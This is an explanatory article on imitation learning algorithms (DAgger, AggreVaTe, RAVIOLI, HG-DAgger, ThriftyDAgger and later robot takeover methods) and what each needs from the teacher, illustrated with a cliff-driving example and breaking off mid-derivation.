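# Imitation learning with DAgger, AggreVaTe, LOLS or comparisons alone, and what each requires from the teacher

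## The problem of learning from a teacher

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from someone or something that already can, instead of by trial and error. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define it as acquiring a policy (a rule for acting) by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, which they call the expert. The expert may be a person, a planning program too slow to run live, or another trained model. The approach is attractive mostly where showing a behaviour is easier than programming it, as in robotics and games.

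Papers usually use the terms "expert" or "reference policy". "Teacher" is safer because some of these methods work with a source of feedback that is not especially good at the task. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis avoid "teacher" because in knowledge distillation it means a network whose full output probabilities a second network learns to match. A teacher in imitation learning need not have output probabilities.

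The simplest way to imitate a teacher is to record the teacher at work and fit a policy to the recording. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation, 2011), AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate, 2014) and LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search, 2015) instead let the partly trained learner act, and the teacher gives feedback on the situations the learner reaches. DAgger requires the teacher to say which action it would take. AggreVaTe and LOLS also require a measured cost and a teacher that can take over partway through. Some later methods only require the teacher to say which of two options is better, and it is not obvious what a learner loses by relying on these comparisons alone.

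### A drive along a cliff

Take a car on a mountain road. The state is everything relevant about the situation at one moment: position, speed, the shape of the road ahead. An action is something the driver can do about it, here steering left, straight on or right. A policy picks an action in each state, and the horizon T is the number of decisions in one attempt. Each decision has a cost C(s, a) between 0 and 1, depending on the state s and the action a. The total cost J of a policy π is the expected sum over the whole attempt:

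J(π) = Σₜ E[C(sₜ, aₜ)], for t from 1 to T

Lower is better, and J cannot exceed T. Papers that maximise rewards are doing the same thing with the sign reversed.

The cost-to-go Q(s, a) is the expected cost from now to the end if the driver takes action a in state s and a specified policy makes every decision after that. A skid that delays a rally driver by half a second may put a beginner in the ditch, so the same action in the same state has a different cost-to-go depending on who drives afterwards.

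*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) uses driving near the edge of a cliff to show that some mistakes matter far more than others. In a version with made-up numbers, the car is at a bend with T = 10 decisions left. If the teacher takes over after this decision, the cost-to-go is 2 for left, which follows the road, and 3 for straight, which puts two wheels on the verge before the car recovers. The cost-to-go for right is 10, because the car goes over the edge and incurs the full cost of 1 at every decision.

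Suppose the learner has one of two teachers. Teacher A steers left at the bend and teacher B steers straight, but they drive equally well afterwards, so the figures 2, 3 and 10 hold for both. A's total cost is 2 and B's is 3. A perfect copy of B would also have a total cost of 3, but a learner that steered left and then drove like B would do better than its teacher, with a total cost of 2.

### What goes wrong with a recording

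Behaviour cloning is supervised learning on recorded demonstrations, with no questions to the teacher during training. The data are pairs of a state and the action the teacher took there, and any standard classifier will do. The trouble is that supervised learning assumes that test examples come from the same source as training examples, and a driver's own actions determine what it sees next. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) describes *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025)

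Offline methods train on the states the teacher visits, but the learner is tested on the states it visits itself. This mismatch is called covariate shift.

Suppose the cloned policy disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the states that the teacher visits. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's total cost over T decisions can then exceed the teacher's by as much as T²ε, a bound that grows with the square of the horizon. The learner stays on the teacher's path until its first mistake, so the chance of at least one mistake in T decisions is at most Tε. After that mistake, the recording may contain nothing like what the learner sees, and in the worst case the learner incurs a cost of 1 at every remaining decision, up to T in all. Multiplying this cost by the chance of a mistake gives the bound of T²ε.

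With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100, which is also the maximum cost of an attempt. The guarantee therefore does not rule out total failure for a policy that agrees with the teacher 99% of the time. At T = 10, the same error rate gives a bound of 1 out of a possible 10. To reduce the bound to 1 at T = 100, the learner could make only one error in ten thousand decisions.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) reports two constructions in which the cost grows quadratically with T, so the bound is not merely loose. In the construction from the 2010 paper, the cloned policy's cost is (1 − εT) times the teacher's cost, plus T²ε. At T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the first term is zero and the cost is 100.

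The other construction, which they credit to Kääriäinen (2006), concerns a program that predicts a sequence one item at a time. In training it sees the correct previous item, and in use it sees its own previous guess. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

which is about 29 at the same values, against a single mistake if errors did not compound. (The formula adds up, over the sequence, the chance that an odd number of slips has occurred so far, as if each slip switched the program from right to wrong or back.) Both are worst cases, and later work identifies settings where T²ε is much too pessimistic.

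### Counting the cost one decision at a time

The performance difference lemma replaces this worst-case reasoning with an exact account. Let Q be the cost-to-go with the teacher driving on. Then

J(learner) − J(teacher) = Σₜ E[Q(sₜ, learner's action) − Q(sₜ, teacher's action)], for t from 1 to T

where sₜ is the state the learner reaches after making all the earlier decisions itself. The states belong to the learner and the costs-to-go to the teacher.

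To prove the lemma, let policy k be the one in which the learner makes the first k decisions and the teacher makes the rest. Policy 0 is the teacher alone and policy T is the learner alone, so the difference in their performance is the sum of the T differences between consecutive policies. Policies t − 1 and t reach decision t with the same distribution of states, because the learner makes the first t − 1 decisions in both. The teacher makes every decision after t in both, so they differ only in who makes decision t. The bracket in the formula is the expected loss from having the learner make that decision instead of the teacher. Adding up the T brackets gives the lemma.

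On the cliff road, suppose the learner steers straight at the bend and then matches Teacher A, except at the sixth decision, where its action has a cost-to-go of 1.4 and A's would have had 0.9. The first deviation adds 1 and the second adds 0.5, so the learner's total cost is 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. The terms in the lemma can also be negative. Relative to Teacher B, steering left at the bend adds 2 − 3 = −1, and a learner that then matches B has a total cost of 2.

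Kakade and Langford (2002) proved the lemma in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* for tasks without a fixed end, in which later rewards count for less. Ross and Bagnell (2014) give the relay proof for a finite horizon in their appendix, and Ross and colleagues had used the same technique in 2011.

Since the lemma holds for any two policies, the learner and teacher can swap roles in it. The states are then the teacher's, which a recording covers, but the cost-to-go is calculated with the learner acting from then on. If the learner cannot recover from a mistake, the difference in cost-to-go between its action and the teacher's can be as large as T. The sum has T terms, each at most T times the error rate at that step, so the bound is again T²ε. Behaviour cloning limits how many errors the learner makes in the teacher's states, but not how much each error adds to the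 total cost.

### Unequal mistakes and moving data

If the brackets in the lemma make up the learner's whole disadvantage, the learner can reduce it by choosing actions that make them small. Ordinary classification is poorly suited to this because it treats all wrong answers as equally bad. Cost-sensitive classification assigns a cost to each possible answer and looks for the policy with the lowest total. For the bend, the training example is the state and the three costs 2, 3 and 10.

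The two criteria can rank policies differently. Over a hundred bends of this kind, one policy might steer straight at ten and left at the rest, while another steers right at two and left at the rest. Ordinary classification with A's choices as the correct answers counts ten errors for the first policy and two for the second, so it ranks the second higher. But the first policy adds 10 × 1 = 10 to the cost, and the second adds 2 × 8 = 16.

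In the full-information setting, the learner sees the cost of every action in a state. In imitation learning, it more often sees only the cost of the one action that was tried. To handle this, Ross and Bagnell suggest fitting a regression that predicts the cost-to-go of each action, then picking the action with the lowest prediction.

A difficulty remains because the relevant states are the ones the learner itself reaches. Whenever training changes the policy, the car gets into different situations, so the data change too. A policy refitted only to the latest batch might learn to return from the verge but forget how to stay on the road.

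Online learning deals with data that shift like this. In round i the learner commits to a policy πᵢ, and only then finds out the loss function ℓᵢ for that round. Over N rounds, a no-regret learner guarantees that

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min over π of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π) ≤ γ(N)

with γ(N) going to zero as N grows. The first term is the learner's average loss. The second is the average loss of the best single policy in the model class, chosen in hindsight with all N rounds on the table. The guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the losses.

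Follow-the-leader, a simple example, uses in each round the policy that would have done best over all earlier rounds combined. Ross and colleagues rely on the fact that it has no regret when the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. For such losses, many no-regret methods close the gap at a rate of roughly 1/N. When there are finitely many policies, randomised methods such as weighted majority also work.

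Regret is measured against the best fixed policy in the class, so a learner can have no regret and still fall off a cliff if every policy in the class handles cliffs badly.

### What to ask the teacher

The bracket in the lemma is also convenient for comparing the kinds of feedback a teacher can give. An action label is the action the teacher would take in a given state. At the bend, A's label is "left" and B's is "straight". A label identifies the action for which the bracket is zero but doesn't give the bracket's value for the other actions. A learner with A's label therefore cannot tell that going straight is a small mistake and going right a fatal one, and a learner with B's label cannot tell that going left would be an improvement.

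Measuring the cost of an action supplies the missing number. Someone tries the action, the teacher takes over the driving, and the learner records the cost of the rest of the drive. Trying all three actions gives 2, 3 and 10 with either teacher, but each measurement requires driving to the end. Ross and Bagnell also allow the teacher to estimate the cost directly.

In a single comparison, the teacher says which of two actions is better, but not by how much. If the teacher's answers are noisier when the actions are closer in value, then how often the teacher picks each action also gives some information about the size of the difference.

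Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, argue that comparisons are enough. Their motivation is that people often find it hard to name the exact best action but much easier to choose between two. They claim a regret bound that matches AggreVaTe's and show that their learner can outperform a teacher who is not optimal. They write that previously only methods like AggreVaTe and LOLS could do that, using the teacher's actions and a reward signal, "a much stronger feedback mode than ours".

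"Regret" has a different meaning in that claim. Sekhari and colleagues sum J(πᵢ) − J(teacher) over the attempts, which compares the learner with its teacher rather than with the best policy in a class. A learner that beats its teacher therefore has negative regret.

The word "stronger" also needs qualification. A comparison gives the learner less information than a measured cost, but in Sekhari and colleagues' model, the teacher compares two actions by the cost-to-go of each, assuming the teacher itself acts afterwards. At the bend, Teacher B would have to judge correctly that left has a lower cost-to-go than straight, even though it steers straight itself.

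## How DAgger learns from action labels

DAgger trains a policy by ordinary supervised learning, as behaviour cloning does, but most of its training states come from the learner's own attempts. It starts with an empty dataset D and an arbitrary policy π̂₁. In the version that Ross and colleagues published in 2011, each round i from 1 to N has five steps:

1. Build the acting policy πᵢ. At each decision it follows the teacher with probability βᵢ and the current learner π̂ᵢ with probability 1 − βᵢ.
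2. Run πᵢ for one or more attempts of T decisions each.
3. Get the teacher's action label for every state along the way, whoever acted there.
4. Add these pairs of state and label to D, which keeps the data from all earlier rounds.
5. Train the next learner, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D.

At the end, DAgger returns the learner that does best on validation.

With β₁ = 1, the teacher drives throughout round 1, so D is an ordinary recording and π̂₂ is a behaviour-cloned policy. In round 2, π̂₂ drives on the mountain road and might put two wheels on the verge. The teacher might label that state "left", back towards the road. The car still goes where π̂₂ steers it, but the next policy trains on an example of what to do on the verge.

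In the simplest version, β drops to zero after round 1. Ross and colleagues also tried βᵢ = pⁱ⁻¹. With p = 0.5, the teacher makes half the decisions in round 2 and a quarter in round 3. This gradual decay is meant to keep the poor early learners from filling D with states that a better policy would never visit. In theory, any schedule works if the average of the βᵢ goes to zero.

Validation matters because the guarantee covers the best of the N learners, which may not be the last one. The best learner is the one that disagrees with the teacher least often in the states it reaches itself. Once the learner chooses every action without the teacher, each new batch of labels measures that rate of disagreement for π̂ᵢ, because π̂ᵢ finished training before the batch was collected. Choosing one of the learners at random before each attempt also satisfies the guarantee.

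DAgger mainly requires an action label for any state the learner reaches, including states that no competent driver would get into. It doesn't use costs, and it never has to reset the car to a particular state. After round 1, the teacher doesn't need to control the car and could label a recording of the attempt, though people may not do this well.

### Recoverability and the guarantee

Each of the T brackets in the performance difference lemma is zero if the learner and the teacher choose the same action. If they disagree, it is at most u, the recoverability: the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher acts from then on. So if the learner disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the states that the learner visits,

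J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε

It remains to show that DAgger finds a learner with a small ε. Let ℓᵢ(π) be the rate at which a policy π disagrees with the teacher in the states of round i. Retraining on all the data so far is follow-the-leader, so for a suitable loss the no-regret property gives

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) ≤ ε_N + γ(N)

where ε_N is the average loss of the best single policy in the model class over all N rounds. When π̂ᵢ drives alone, ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) is its disagreement rate in its own states. At least one of the N learners does no worse than the average, so its rate is at most ε_N + γ(N). For strongly convex losses γ(N) shrinks roughly as 1/N, and after about uT rounds the product uT·γ(N) no longer grows with the horizon. With ε now standing for ε_N, this gives

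J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε + O(1)

where O(1) is a constant that does not depend on T.

Because a count of disagreements is not convex, the theorem uses a strongly convex loss that is never smaller than the count. The theorem's ε is therefore usually somewhat larger than the actual error rate. While β is above zero, the states in D come from a mixture of the teacher and the learner, so their distribution differs from the one the learner would produce alone. Ross and colleagues bound this difference in round i by 2Tβᵢ. If β decays geometrically, the effect on the guarantee is negligible after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T.

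At T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 5, the main term is 5, compared with a bound of 100 for behaviour cloning. However, cloning's ε is an error rate on the states the teacher visits, while DAgger's covers the states the learners visit, which may be harder to fit. The guarantee is agnostic, meaning that it compares the learner only with the best policy in its class and does not require that policy to copy the teacher perfectly.

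The size of u depends on the task. If the only cost is disagreeing with the teacher, u is at most 1. It is also small when the teacher can get back to its usual path within a few decisions. At the cliff bend, with teacher A and only ten decisions left, u is 10 − 2 = 8. With a hundred decisions left, going over the edge would add a cost close to 100, so u would be about as large as T and the bound would be T²ε again. On a road where a single slip is fatal, DAgger's guarantee is no better than behaviour cloning's, because labels for what to do after the fall don't help.

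The theory also requires a discouragingly large number of rounds. The derivation uses uT rounds, about 500 here, and assumes unlimited data in each. With only a few attempts per round, the theorem requires on the order of u²T² rounds, or 250,000, although Ross and colleagues suggest that a finer analysis might make the growth nearly linear in T. Their experiments ran for 20 rounds.

### The 2011 experiments, and planners as teachers

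In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a linear controller steered a kart five times a second from the screen image, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. A human supplied the steering labels, and each round consisted of one lap, or about 1,000 labelled states. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the human's laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. SMILe, a 2010 predecessor of DAgger that chooses at random among all the policies trained so far, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and did not fall at all after 15.

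In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the result of every button press. The learner saw only features of the screen. It collected 5,000 labelled states a round, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. After 20 rounds it covered 2,980 units on average if the planner acted only in round 1, and 3,030 if the planner's probability of choosing each action halved every round (βᵢ = 0.5ⁱ⁻¹). The difference is under 2%, but Ross and colleagues explain it plausibly. Early learners got stuck against obstacles and filled the data with copies of the same situation, and an occasional move by the planner freed them. The cloned policy never learned to free itself, because the planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle.

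The third task was reading handwritten words one letter at a time. A classifier that looked at each letter separately got 82% of characters right. Adding the previous letter as an input raised this to 83.6% when the classifier was trained on the correct previous letters, and to 85.5% when DAgger trained it on its own previous guesses. The gain is small, probably because the previous guess is only a small part of the input. SEARN, an older method for such tasks, did about as well as DAgger on this task, but DAgger beat it on Super Mario.

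The best teacher for plain DAgger is still a program that can easily label any state. A large language model that corrects a smaller one's outputs is a similar kind of teacher. In *GN0* (2026), a navigation model explores simulated environments, and a planner relabels every state the model visits with the best next waypoint and the best discrete action. For missions that involve following a person, the planner derives the labels from the person's recorded path.

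However, a perfect planner does not guarantee a good student. *IndustryNav* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested navigation in 24 simulated warehouses with moving forklifts and workers. The planner, which uses the full map, reached every goal. The DAgger policy, which gets only a depth image and the positions of itself and the goal, reached 52.08% of them, against 73.56% for a policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On 24 tasks in six warehouses held out of training, DAgger succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 45.83% when it had trained on other routes in the same warehouses. PPO fell by a similar amount, from 66.67% to 41.67%, so the poor transfer is not specific to imitation. The student's limited inputs can explain the gap between it and its teacher. If two situations look alike to the student but call for different actions on the map, no policy in its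 class can match all the labels, and ε stays high however many rounds it trains.

### What the labels leave out at the cliff

Action labels don't show how bad each mistake is, so DAgger with teacher A counts going straight and going right at the bend as one error each. This does no harm if the learner can copy A everywhere, but a learner that can't has no way to prefer the less serious mistakes.

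The learner can even be rewarded for high-cost mistakes. Ross and Bagnell point out that a teacher may be very easy to imitate once the car has gone over the cliff, because it labels every state after that "straight". With ten decisions left, suppose one policy steers right at the bend, goes over the cliff, and then agrees with all nine of A's remaining labels. Another stays on the road but goes straight at two bends where A would steer left, adding 1 to its total cost each time. The first policy disagrees with A in 10% of its states and has a total cost of 10, while the second disagrees in 20% and has a total cost of 4, so validation by agreement with the teacher picks the first.

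The guarantee still holds here, and the bound is exact. With u = 8, T = 10 and ε = 0.1, uTε is 8, and adding A's cost of 2 gives a bound of 10. Choosing among the learners by their driving costs would avoid the bad pick, but someone would have to measure those costs, which DAgger otherwise does not require.

With teacher B, steering left counts as an error, and more rounds only make the learner more consistent in going straight.

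### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

DAgger also needs many labels. The Super Mario runs used 100,000, from 20 rounds of 5,000, which a planner can easily provide. The kart runs used about 20,000, or a little over an hour of continuous steering at five labels a second. A person can manage that for one track, but many of the labels in later rounds confirm what the learner already does correctly.

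Selective sampling means asking for a label only where the answer could change the learner's choice. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) presents RAVIOLI, a version with guarantees. In this setting, a noisy teacher draws each answer at random, with probabilities that depend on an unknown score for each action. The learner fits a model of these scores to the answers it has received. The margin in a state is the probability of the most likely answer minus that of the runner-up.

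In each new state, the learner calculates Δ, the most that any model that still fits the past answers could differ from its current model there. It asks for a label if its predicted margin is at most 2γΔ, where γ limits how quickly the probabilities can change with the scores. Otherwise, all of these models favour the same action, so the learner takes it without asking.

Suppose there are finitely many candidate models, |F| for each decision, and the teacher's margin is at least μ in every state that its own best policy visits. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret summed over all attempts is then at most

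T² log|F| / μ²

and the number of labels is at most this figure multiplied by the eluder dimension. The eluder dimension measures how often a new state can surprise a learner that fits all earlier ones, and for linear models it is about the number of parameters. Neither bound grows with the number of attempts, so a learner that keeps practising eventually asks almost nothing.

RAVIOLI needs a weaker margin assumption than DAgger does. Sekhari and colleagues observe that DAgger's analysis with a noisy teacher would require confident answers in every state the learner might reach, but a human driver may well be unsure what to do in an unfamiliar emergency. RAVIOLI needs the teacher to be confident only in the states that the teacher's best policy visits. However, its guarantee assumes realizability, meaning that the true model of the teacher is among the candidates, which DAgger's agnostic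 bound does not require.

Noise also makes recordings far less useful. Sekhari and colleagues construct a task in which the teacher's margin is above 1/4 along the best policy's route, yet any method that learns only from recordings of the noisy teacher needs on the order of 2ᵀ of them, or about a million for T = 20. Roughly speaking, such a teacher hardly ever completes an attempt without a slip, so its recordings contain little about the later part of the correct route. An interactive learner can go there itself and ask the teacher what to do. Methods like AggreVaTe also fail on this task, because they would let the noisy teacher finish the attempt.

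The experiments with RAVIOLI used CartPole, a small simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart. RAVIOLI performed as well as learners that ask the teacher at every step, but it asked far fewer questions. Computing Δ exactly is hard for a large neural network. Robotics researchers have mostly relied on cruder measures of the learner's uncertainty, or on a person watching the robot.

### Letting the teacher take over

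Plain DAgger is awkward for human teachers because they must label actions without full control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that drivers depend on feedback from the car. When the learner has all the control (β = 0), turning the wheel does nothing. When control switches at random between driver and learner (β between 0 and 1), the driver perceives a lag in the steering and overcorrects, and those overcorrections go into the dataset as labels.

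Human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) therefore lets the human take full control at any time. The learner drives until the human judges that it has entered an unsafe region, and the human then steers back to safety and returns control. HG-DAgger adds only the states and actions from these takeovers to D and, as before, trains the learner on all of D.

A teacher who corrects the learner by taking over has to watch all the time, react fast enough and be able to drive from wherever the learner has ended up. DAgger's guarantee also no longer applies directly, because its proof requires labels from all the states the learner visits, while takeovers provide labels only after the human notices a problem, and only along the path the human then chooses.

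Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between parked cars. Each method started from a policy cloned on 10,000 labels and collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as its β fell and the human had less control. This is consistent with the argument about lag, but the experiment did not test that explanation separately. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy had 1 collision and left the road 6 times, DAgger's policy had 1 collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. Judging from the collision rates, the cloned policy and DAgger's each drove only about a kilometre, and Kelly and colleagues treat these results more as a reason for further testing than as proof.

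Constant watching becomes impractical when one person supervises several robots, so in robot-gated methods the robot decides when to request help. ThriftyDAgger (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) requests a takeover if a state is novel or risky. Novelty is the disagreement among several policies trained on different samples of the data. Risk is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete the task from that state. Estimating this chance requires a small addition to the action labels, a signal of when an attempt has succeeded. The user sets a limit on requests, such as 1% of time steps, and the program derives the novelty and risk thresholds from it.

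Hoque and colleagues gave every method 30 initial demonstrations of a simulated task, threading a ring over a peg. The cloned policy received extra demonstrations instead of takeovers. The table shows the average number of takeovers and human actions per successful training episode, and success refers to the finished policy working alone.

| Method | Who decides on a takeover | Takeovers | Human actions | Success |
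|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | no takeovers | – | – | 24/100 |
| SafeDAgger | robot | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24/100 |
| LazyDAgger | robot | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48/100 |
| HG-DAgger | human | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57/100 |
| ThriftyDAgger | robot | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73/100 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the human least often but collected more than twice as many human actions as HG-DAgger, because it hands control back to the robot late. Some of its lead may come from having more labels. Removing either the novelty test or the risk test lowered its success to 49. On a surgical robot routing a cable around pegs, the final policies succeeded in 12 of 15 trials for ThriftyDAgger and 10 of 15 for HG-DAgger, while the cloned policy never succeeded. The difference between ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger is too small to rank them.

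ThriftyDAgger's clearest advantage was in supervising a fleet. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots, and with the robot-gated methods they also played a memory card game between requests for help. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, where people had to watch all three robots and had no time for the game.

### Takeovers in the robots of 2026

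Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers typically train them on demonstrations first, then correct them with takeovers. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) reports results by round for folding a box and hanging up a jacket. A policy trained on human demonstrations completed 6.82% of the task steps on average, then 50.68% after one round of takeovers and 79.77% after two. Each round got the robot further into the task, so the next corrections could address later failures. Part of the first jump may come simply from adding robot data, since the initial demonstrations came from people wearing or holding sensors.

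Evidence from clothes folding suggests that more demonstrations would not have had the same effect. According to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), extra demonstrations brought diminishing returns, while human interventions when the policy failed continued to improve it.

Developers disagree about what to do with the parts of an attempt where the robot was in control. HG-DAgger discards them. *Pixel-UMI* got better results by training on the whole of each corrected attempt, including the robot's actions, than by training on the takeovers alone, which gave 47.27% and 69.77% after the two rounds. Keeping the robot's actions assumes that the human approved of them by not intervening, which is least plausible just before a takeover. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a garment-folding contest, addresses this by weighting the training data. Human corrections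 get the highest weight, the robot's uninterrupted actions get a low weight, and its actions in the five seconds before each takeover get zero weight.

Handing control from the robot to the operator takes engineering. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a robot with many-jointed hands whose software buffers the last five seconds, so the operator can rewind to a chosen point before taking over. To keep the hand from jerking, the software then blends from the robot's last command to the operator's over two seconds, but it records the operator's unblended command as the label. After each round, the developers retrain from the same public starting model on all the data, much as in the 2011 algorithm.

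A takeover's usefulness as training data depends on its timing. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *TimelyDAgger* that an early takeover spends the expert's time on movements the robot already does well, while a late one can miss the movement the robot needed to learn. Their program requests help when the network's internal features look unlike those from successful demonstrations, then adjusts its threshold after each takeover. It counts a request as too late if the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, and too early if the robot would have made the same first moves as the expert. On 11 simulated tasks, with the same number of expert actions allowed, this method had higher success rates than the alternatives in most settings.

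Other projects try to reduce the human effort each correction takes. In *RoboPrompt* (2026), the user gives the robot occasional steering hints instead of taking full control. On three real tasks, each round of training raised the success rate and reduced the number of hints needed in the next. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second trained agent decides when to intervene and what corrective action to take, and the human remains as a safety backstop.

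*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) stops using takeovers once they have produced a reasonable policy, because the number of operators can't grow as fast as a fleet of robots. Its policies are first trained with demonstrations and HG-DAgger on several robots at once. After that, the robots learn only from their own successful attempts, with extra weight on the stretches that most resemble the moments before a failure. With 96 robots, success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3% (95 to 118 of 120 trials). The operators still reset each scene and recorded whether each attempt succeeded, but no longer supplied actions.

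## How AggreVaTe learns from measured costs

AggreVaTe keeps DAgger's cycle of acting, adding to a dataset and retraining, but its dataset holds measured costs instead of action labels.

The 2014 algorithm by Ross and Bagnell starts with an empty dataset D and an arbitrary policy π̂₁. In each round i from 1 to N, it makes m attempts with five steps each:

1. Pick a decision t at random from 1 to T.
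2. Start a new attempt and let the current learner π̂ᵢ make the first t − 1 decisions.
3. Try some action a in the state s that the learner has reached.
4. Let the teacher make every decision from t + 1 to T.
5. Add up the costs from decision t to the end and store the total in D, together with s, t and a.

After the m attempts, AggreVaTe trains the next learner, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on all of D using cost-sensitive classification. As in DAgger, the teacher may also make some of the early decisions, with probability βᵢ. By default, it makes all of them in round 1 and none in later rounds. After the final round, AggreVaTe returns the learner that does best on validation.

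Suppose the cliff bend is the first of ten decisions and the learner has teacher B, who steers straight there. AggreVaTe tries an action at the bend in one attempt in ten, and records a cost of 2 for left, 3 for straight or 10 for right. If it chooses the action at random, it needs 55 attempts on average to try all three. After that, the learner steers left at the bend, although B never does. DAgger would get a label for the bend from every attempt, but the label would always be "straight".

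AggreVaTe tries one action per attempt, and the regression described earlier combines results from similar states to predict a cost for each action. AggreVaTe can therefore compare actions without returning to exactly the same state.

### What the teacher has to provide

AggreVaTe requires the teacher to take control in whatever state the learner has reached and act until the episode ends. Its dataset contains no action labels, so the teacher never has to say what it would do. Sekhari and colleagues summarise methods like AggreVaTe as using the teacher's actions and a reward signal, which understates what they require.

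The teacher has to do a lot of driving to produce each measured cost. With T = 100, the teacher makes about 50 decisions on average for each example, so 100 examples take about 5,000 decisions. In DAgger, 5,000 decisions from the teacher would produce 5,000 labels. Ross and Bagnell concede that DAgger is more practical in many settings for this reason. They suggest training a reasonable policy with DAgger, then refining it with a few rounds of AggreVaTe. The problem is smaller in tasks like parsing a sentence, where a program can often calculate the teacher's cost-to-go quickly.

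Someone or something also has to measure the cost, or the teacher has to estimate it. Even a crude estimate can help. If B put the cost of steering right at 8 instead of 10, the ranking of the three actions would stay the same. But B might wrongly believe that going straight costs less than steering left, because B itself goes straight. The learner would then copy this mistake, which measuring the costs could correct.

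AggreVaTe can only be used where trying bad actions is acceptable. With random choices, a third of the attempts that stop at the bend send the car over the cliff, which is fine in a simulator but not on a real road. Ross and Bagnell call uniform random choice simple and effective but inefficient, and they point to contextual bandit algorithms, which choose what to try based on earlier results. Such algorithms would need fewer attempts, but they would still have to learn that steering right is bad.

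A teacher that does a task well alone may not be good at taking over from a learner partway through. Evidence for this comes from on-policy distillation, in which a smaller language model writes text and a larger one supplies its probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) at each position, much as a DAgger teacher labels the learner's states. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) had several versions of a teacher model finish the same student solutions, cut off at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length. Across eight benchmarks, reinforcement learning that made the teacher better at solving problems alone did not make it correspondingly better at finishing the student's attempts. A teacher trained on the student's partial solutions was better at finishing them, although it was worse at solving problems from the start.

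*Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) trains its teacher in a similar way, with a reward that depends only on the final answer. The teacher can therefore correct or abandon the student's line of reasoning. In both projects the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, so the measured outcomes affect the student only by improving the teacher. A teacher that cannot rescue the learner's attempts is a more direct problem for AggreVaTe, because the teacher's failures go into the dataset as costs, and an action that a better teacher could have built on would be recorded with a high cost.

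### A regret bound in place of an error bound

With unlimited data in each round, Ross and Bagnell prove that the best of the N learners satisfies

J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + T(ε_class + ε_regret) + O(Q_max T log T / (αN))

ε_class depends on the single policy in the model class that does best on the states from all N rounds. It is the average amount by which this policy's action costs more than the cheapest action in the same state, if the teacher acts afterwards. ε_regret is the online learner's regret, which goes to zero as N grows if the learner is no-regret. The last term accounts for the rounds in which the teacher makes some of the early decisions. Q_max is the teacher's largest cost-to-go, and α sets how fast the teacher's share falls (βᵢ is at most (1 − α)ⁱ⁻¹). This term also goes to zero as N grows, which leaves an excess cost of Tε_class.

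DAgger's corresponding term is uTε, where ε counts disagreements and u assigns each one the cost of the worst possible mistake. AggreVaTe doesn't need u because ε_class already includes the cost of each mistake. In the earlier example, DAgger wrongly ranked the policy that went over the cliff above the one that went straight at two bends. The first policy made one mistake that cost 8, or 0.8 per decision over ten decisions. The second made two mistakes that cost 1 each, or 0.2 per decision. Multiplying by T gives their actual excess costs, 8 and 2, so AggreVaTe prefers the second policy.

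Ross and Bagnell call their result a regret reduction and DAgger's an error reduction. A regret bound includes only the cost that a better choice would have avoided, whereas an error bound includes everything the learner fails to predict. Suppose there are rocks in the middle of the road, and the teacher passes each one on the left or the right at random, equally fast either way. No policy can predict the side, so even a faultless driver disagrees with the teacher half the time. If one decision in ten involves a rock, ε is 0.05. With T = 10 and u = 8 because of a cliff elsewhere, DAgger's bound allows an excess cost of 4. The rocks add nothing to ε_class in AggreVaTe's bound, because both ways round them have the same cost-to-go.

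### When the learner beats the teacher

AggreVaTe's theorem understates what the learner can achieve. The performance difference lemma compares the learner's action with the teacher's. In their proof, Ross and Bagnell replace the cost-to-go of the teacher's action with that of the cheapest action, which is never higher. Keeping the difference between the two gives, for rounds in which the learner drives alone,

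average J(learner) = J(teacher) + T(ε_class + ε_regret) − G

where the average is over the N learners and

G = Σₜ E[Q(sₜ, teacher's action) − minₐ Q(sₜ, a)], for t from 1 to T

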